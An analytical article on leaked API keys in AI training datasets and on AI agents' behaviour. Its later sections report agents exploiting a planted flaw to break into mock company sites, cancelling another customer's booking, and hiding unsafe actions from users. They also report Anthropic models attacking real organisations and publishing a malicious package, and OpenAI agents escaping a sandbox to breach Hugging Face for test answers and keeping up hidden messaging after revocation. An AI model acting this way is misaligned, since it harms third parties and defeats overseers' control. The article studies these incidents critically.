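Many of the keys give access to little of value. The median MongoDB database was only 2.8 megabytes, and the database names suggest that many came from tutorials and hobby projects, though the largest held 618 gigabytes. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, which drew on several sources of leaks, mainly Hugging Face, also concluded that the typical Amazon key opens an abandoned experiment. But 17.9 percent of the Amazon keys from Hugging Face were root keys, which control an entire account.

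Ayrey writes that one secret gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 3.7 percent of the world's population, or about 300 million people. The claim is hard to assess because he names neither the owner nor the type of data, though he promises a separate post. He also says that his team read no stored data, but does not explain how they estimated the number of people without reading it.

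### The $920,000 estimate

The datasets also held 11,496 live keys to AI services, whose owners pay for whatever a thief uses. Ayrey puts the possible theft at about $920,000 a year, counting only OpenAI and Anthropic keys at the $100 monthly spending limit that each company sets by default for new paying customers:

(742 OpenAI keys + 26 Anthropic keys) × $100 × 12 months = $921,600

He calls this "the floor" because, he says, many customers have higher limits. But a spending limit doesn't show that an account has any money in it. Demir and colleagues list the login test that TruffleHog runs for each service, and the one for OpenAI only identifies the key's owner, so a key can pass even if the owner's credit has run out. Several keys may also belong to one account and share its limit, and the total holds only if no owner notices the theft for a whole year.

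Truffle Security could see what 1,059 of the Amazon accounts behind leaked keys spent in July 2026. The median was three cents, but the total was $420,631, an average of about $400, because 50 accounts spent more than $1,000 each. These bills show how active the accounts are, not how much a thief could charge to them. Still, if the AI accounts are similar, most are dormant and a few belong to large customers. Anthropic's limits go up to $200,000 a month, so a handful of keys with that limit would outweigh all the others. The real figure could be well below or well above $920,000, so that number is an illustration, not a minimum.

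### Do models learn from the keys?

The scans did not test whether models learn to hardcode secrets from the data. Leon writes only that exposure to hardcoded secrets "likely contributes", along with other datasets, later stages of training and the user's prompt. He argues that a model in training can't distinguish a live key from a dead or made-up one, so every hardcoded example has the same effect. If so, the relevant measure is how often the training data shows any hardcoded key compared with how often it shows the safe way of loading one, rather than his count of live secrets. He measured neither frequency.

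Pawel Bulowski, who directs generative AI at the car technology company Aptiv, was less careful. He told the technology news site The Stack that models trained on exposed keys "start to assume that this is a common practice" and repeat it.

Ayrey's BSidesSF talk suggested that the preparation of training data could make the problem worse. Some people who prepare code datasets run each program in an isolated test environment and keep those that work. A program with its key written into the code will run there, but one that loads the key from protected storage will fail because the storage is missing, so the test would favour insecure code. This is plausible, but Conference Intel's AI-generated review of the talk includes no measurement of the effect.

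Few studies have tested the idea directly. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, trained one small model on 113,811 Python functions and another on the same set minus the 6 percent that a security checker had flagged, some of them for hardcoded passwords. When asked for code to look up a user in a database, the first model wrote a query that an attacker could hijack, while the second attempted a safe one. But most of the code from both models was too broken to judge, and the researchers call their evidence "weak but supporting". None of their five prompts asked for code that needs an API key. He (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers and found that flawed code has several causes, including the quality of the training data, the model's design and the prompt. The review lists controlled studies of cause and effect as an open need.

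*Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models can repeat particular keys. The researchers obtained six keys from three widely used models: three from Qwen3-27B, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from GPT-Codex 5.3. They found each key in public code on GitHub. The models had almost certainly memorised the keys, because they were very unlikely to produce matching strings of that length by chance. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the keys still worked. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports an earlier finding that commercial code-completion tools had exposed thousands of hardcoded credentials, at least two of which were still valid.

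Copying probably adds to this risk, because models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. But a thief can find keys in public datasets more easily by downloading the data and running a scanner, as Truffle Security did, than by extracting them from a model. Memorisation matters more when a company trains a model on private code that outsiders can't search.

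### Who should clean up?

Truffle Security blames neither Common Crawl nor Hugging Face. Leon writes that Common Crawl is not at fault for keys that developers put on their own pages and should not have to remove them. Ayrey says much the same of Hugging Face and the people who publish datasets there, since they share snapshots of material that was already public. Martin Greenfield, who runs the security company Quod Orbis, told The Stack that responsibility "falls squarely on developers".

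This defence is weaker for chat logs. Conversations with a chatbot are normally private, so publishing them in a dataset may be what exposes the credentials they contain. Ayrey asks publishers to scan their data before release, which would catch many such cases. His company has an interest in that advice, but publishers can follow it using only the company's free scanner.

Leon writes in *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets* that Hugging Face already runs TruffleHog on every new or changed file and emails the user if it finds a live secret. For customers on its Enterprise plan, the site also automatically revokes Hugging Face tokens that appear in a public project. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, later contributed code that lets TruffleHog scan the site's new storage service.

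Ayrey says that so many keys still work partly because people ignore the warning emails. His own findings suggest that it's also because the emails often go to the wrong person. Every live cloud or database key that his team could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher. A publisher who gets the warning can delete the key from the dataset but can't revoke it, and the owner may never hear about it. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of apps hosted on Hugging Face, found that the TruffleHog scans also missed many hardcoded tokens.

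Notifying the owners of so many leaked keys is difficult. In 2025, Leon's team decided against writing to about 12,000 website owners because many would not know what an API key was, and their email systems might treat the messages as spam. The team instead contacted the services that had issued the most keys, and says that they revoked or replaced several thousand. For the Hugging Face scan, the company wrote directly to the owners of the most dangerous keys before publication and asked issuers to revoke others in bulk. It later made this approach permanent in its Secrets Revocation Program.

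Mass email may work better than Leon expected. Demir and colleagues notified 2,435 website owners and other companies through 9,746 addresses, and about half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks. Going through the issuers does not always get keys shut off. Truffle Security checked 7,590 working Amazon keys that belonged to individual users within an account and found that Amazon had already spotted and restricted 12 percent of them, some at least three years earlier, without shutting them off.

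## What does Ayrey say about AI coding tools and agents?

Leon's search of Common Crawl grew out of a test of the advice chatbots give programmers. In *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, Leon (2024) asked popular language models for two short Python programs, one to post a message in Slack and the other to charge one dollar through the payment company Stripe. He tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as open models, and gives the total as ten in his summary but nine in the body of the post.

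The choice of services allowed a rough comparison, because Slack's documentation instructed programmers to load the key from outside the code, while Stripe's showed it hardcoded. Most of the models hardcoded keys, often even for Slack, so they can't simply have been copying the official examples. The newest models did best. The test was small, with about twenty answers if Leon gave each model each request once.

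A model that answers this way writes a placeholder instead of a real key, so a leak happens only when the programmer fills in a real key and publishes the file. Leon worried most about people with no coding experience, who may not know that the key belongs elsewhere.

Leon also tried the same requests in VS Code, a popular program for writing code, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model loaded the key safely when he asked for changes to a file, but hardcoded it when he used the chat window. A filter labelled the mistake "Hardcoded Credentials", but VS Code still showed the insecure code, with a small line reading "1 vulnerability" that he overlooked the first ten times. He thought better filtering by such programs was the best short-term hope, and that models might later unlearn hardcoding.

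Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may not have the habit. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) examined 16 pieces of code by three much newer models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and found no hardcoded credentials. An automated scorer had raised ten alarms about hardcoded credentials and three other faults, but all ten were false. In several cases, it had flagged code that guarded against the fault.

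Sixteen clean samples are weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as one in six. The study also used different tasks from Leon's and tested only Anthropic's models. The researchers found other problems when they searched the same code for a longer list of faults. One program by Opus 4.8 let people download files without logging in and gave out every user's name and email address, and a secret scanner would not catch either fault.

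### Thirty copied websites

In spring 2026, Ayrey ran his own experiment on what AI agents do when a task goes wrong, and titled his post about it *Claude Tried to Hack 30 Companies. Nobody Asked It To.* Truffle Security's *LLM Safety Tests*, which contains the code and data, describes 30 mock websites imitating those of large companies such as Amazon, Boeing and Disney. The agents never touched the companies' real systems.

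The agent was asked to find a particular article, using a single tool that fetched web pages. Nobody told it to hack anything. The page that should have led to the article always failed, and its error message revealed some of the site's code, including a common type of database flaw that Ayrey's team had planted. The agent could get the article only by exploiting that flaw.

The team ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 thirty times each on every site, for 900 runs per model and 1,800 in total. Each hidden article contained a made-up document number, and the team counted a run as a break-in if the agent's answer included that number. This method doesn't count failed attempts, so the agents may have tried to break in more often than the results show.

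*Protect Your Website*, a post on the freelancers' site Contra, says Claude Opus broke in 70 percent of the time "across 1,800 runs". Opus accounted for only 900 of those runs, so it is unclear whether the rate is for Opus alone or for both models. If it is for Opus alone, the model broke in about 630 times. If it is for both, there were about 1,260 break-ins, and the rate for Opus could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

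Even by the lower count, these models would readily break into a website to finish a harmless errand. The agents also had some reason to think the sites were real. In a sample record, one agent requests a page at aboutamazon.com, the address of Amazon's actual news site.

But the test's design made a break-in unusually likely. The error message pointed to the flaw, so the agent barely had to look for it. The agent also had no legitimate way to get the article, so the test can't show how often a model would choose hacking over a slower, legitimate one. It shows only how often the model failed to stop and tell the user that the page was broken.

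The 1,800 runs also had limited variety, because all 30 sites had the same kind of flaw. Truffle Security tried six types of flaw in a separate test program, which can also run models from OpenAI and Google, but its description of the project gives no break-in rates for them.

### Errors without a planted flaw

Agents also misbehave without such an obvious temptation. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) cite Ayrey's result as an anecdote about what agents do with detailed error messages. They then tested more ordinary problems, such as missing files and web pages that no longer exist. In 64.9 percent of 2,000 runs, the agent did something unsafe that they rated medium or high severity. In half of those cases, it did not tell the user.

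That percentage isn't comparable with Ayrey's, because the Cornell researchers counted much more than break-ins. Their list includes searching through unrelated files, contacting strangers and making false claims about what the agent had done. They also used a language model to grade the runs, with categories that people had reviewed.

In one of their trial runs, an agent could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it collected every text file from the researcher's public code projects. One file contained an AI safety test with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security became involved.

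The Cornell results also show that the agent program running a model affects how the model behaves. After GPT-5 encountered a missing web page, it went on to probe or scrape unrelated parts of the web in 18 of 120 runs with one agent program and in 83 of 120 with another. Ayrey's team used a simple agent program of its own, so the team's results may not apply to the products that people use.

Another security company, Aikido, found similar behaviour in one of the models that Ayrey tested. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that Aikido re-created a real incident by asking the model to use a simulated gym booking system. The model got around a limit on booking times in nine of ten runs, and in two runs it cancelled another customer's reservation. Aikido used OpenClaw, a widely available agent program, so the problem isn't confined to Truffle Security's set-up. However,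 ten runs is a small sample, and Aikido, like Truffle Security, sells security products.

### When Claude reached real companies

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Chan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. A later review found a fourth incident, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026).

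These models were supposed to break into simulated targets as an exercise, and they were told that they had no internet access. A faulty set-up had left the connection open, and the instructions did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted Anthropic's disclosure on his blog, noted that Claude attacked one company because its name matched a fictional one in the test.

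The incidents make similar headlines but don't confirm Ayrey's finding. His agents were given a harmless task and chose a harmful way to do it, whereas Anthropic's models were told to attack and failed to recognise where the exercise ended.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 made that mistake and then published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 systems installed. It used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But in follow-up experiments, it was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so it may have doubted the simulation more than it wrote down.

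Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated its ability to reach the system as permission to attack it. It attacked significantly less often when the researchers added signs that attacking was unauthorised. A version of Ayrey's experiment with a clear warning on each site would show whether warnings also reduce attacks when the agent's task is harmless.

When the researchers re-created the incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Ayrey's results for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 may therefore overstate the problem in current models, but 30 percent is still high for a product that people trust with their accounts.

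### Leaked keys in the Hugging Face attack

Ayrey argues that AI agents make leaked keys more dangerous, and his main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped the AI companies' incidents together despite their different causes. Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake, while OpenAI's agents got out on their own.

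OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. Underhill's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents first broke into a software store inside OpenAI and left one another notes there about the flaws they had found. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents overloaded the store in early July, causing an outage that led OpenAI to investigate.

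The attack on Hugging Face came a few days after the outage. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet, then broke into the site, apparently to get the answers to the test they were taking. Investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026).

Ayrey's post about the case on Truffle Security's blog is titled *The 14 leaked API keys that fueled OpenAI's Hugging Face attack*. OpenAI said that the agents had used exposed logins to get into four accounts at four public services. According to OpenAI, the agents routed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only looked at the other two. The two counts may not conflict, because one account can have several keys and Ayrey may have included keys from another stage of the attack.

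The word "fueled" fits OpenAI's account less well. The agents escaped through a software flaw, and the leaked logins then gave them a useful base outside. Credentials did matter again inside Hugging Face, where the agents collected reusable ones that opened internal production systems, according to GitGuardian. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

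In his post on the scan of Hugging Face's datasets, Ayrey says that the role of stolen keys in the incident makes revocation more urgent. The incident partly supports him, because the agents would have lost a relay and a place to store data if the owners of the exposed accounts had revoked those logins. It is less clear that faster revocation would have helped inside Hugging Face because, as GitGuardian notes, the disclosures do not give the age of the credentials there.

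Revocation also failed to stop the agents inside OpenAI. Scientific American reports that the company rebuilt the compromised software store, revoked credentials and deleted the agents' notes, but the agents found another way to exchange messages and carried on. Ayrey's colleague Luke Marshall has written that OpenAI's agents also exploited a flaw that lets attackers take over Ruby accounts, two months before Truffle Security discovered it. An agent that can find new flaws does not need leaked keys, though a working key makes access easier.

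Truffle Security has described another case in which an AI agent found a key on public GitHub and used it to take more secrets from a cloud vault, all within five minutes. The simple bots of a decade ago were also fast, but they looked for keys they already knew how to use. An agent may be able to work out what an unfamiliar key opens, as Ayrey's researchers had to do by hand with the CISA key. If so, thieves would have reason to steal obscure keys they once ignored.

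### Stolen keys and copied models

In *Model Distillation: Why Attackers Want Your API Keys*, Ayrey gives another reason thieves want keys to AI services. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student can pick up some of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost of developing it. If the developer uses a stolen key, the key's owner pays for the answers, and the AI company sees the owner's account instead of the thief's.

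If thieves use a leaked AI key to collect answers for distillation, the key can be worth more to them than the bill it runs up. Ayrey's $920,000 estimate for the keys on Hugging Face covers only the bills. But spending limits also restrict how many answers a thief can collect, so a large distillation project would need many ordinary keys or a few that belong to big customers. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were apparently after test answers rather than training data, so that attack is not an example of distillation.

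### Worms and cryptography

Ayrey expects self-spreading malware that uses AI. He presented a laboratory demonstration at BSidesSF in 2025, and Conference Intel summarises the talk in *Let's Talk About the AI Apocalypse*. In June 2026, a University of Toronto team (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) reported a working laboratory prototype in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*.

Ayrey is much less worried about an attack on cryptography that Anthropic published in late 2026. The attack uses lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which mathematicians use to build codes and to break them. Truffle Security checked 911 million websites and classed about 530 million (58 percent) as vulnerable. Ayrey titled his post *Anthropic's New Lattice Attack Could Break the Internet (in 340 Nonagintillion Years)*. A nonagintillion is 1 followed by 273 zeros, and the universe is about 14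 billion years old, so by his estimate the attack is useless in practice.

The title makes fun of alarming headlines, though Ayrey is fond of them himself. FOSDEM's *Dylan Ayrey* (2026) lists his talk in the open-source conference's Legal & Policy track as "Let's end open source together with this one simple trick". His alarm and his scepticism both suit his business. He warns about attackers who use working keys, which his company finds, and plays down an attack that doesn't need them. Other people can check the arithmetic behind the lattice estimate, so it doesn't depend on his business interest, but it applies only to this attack, not to any faster one that may follow.
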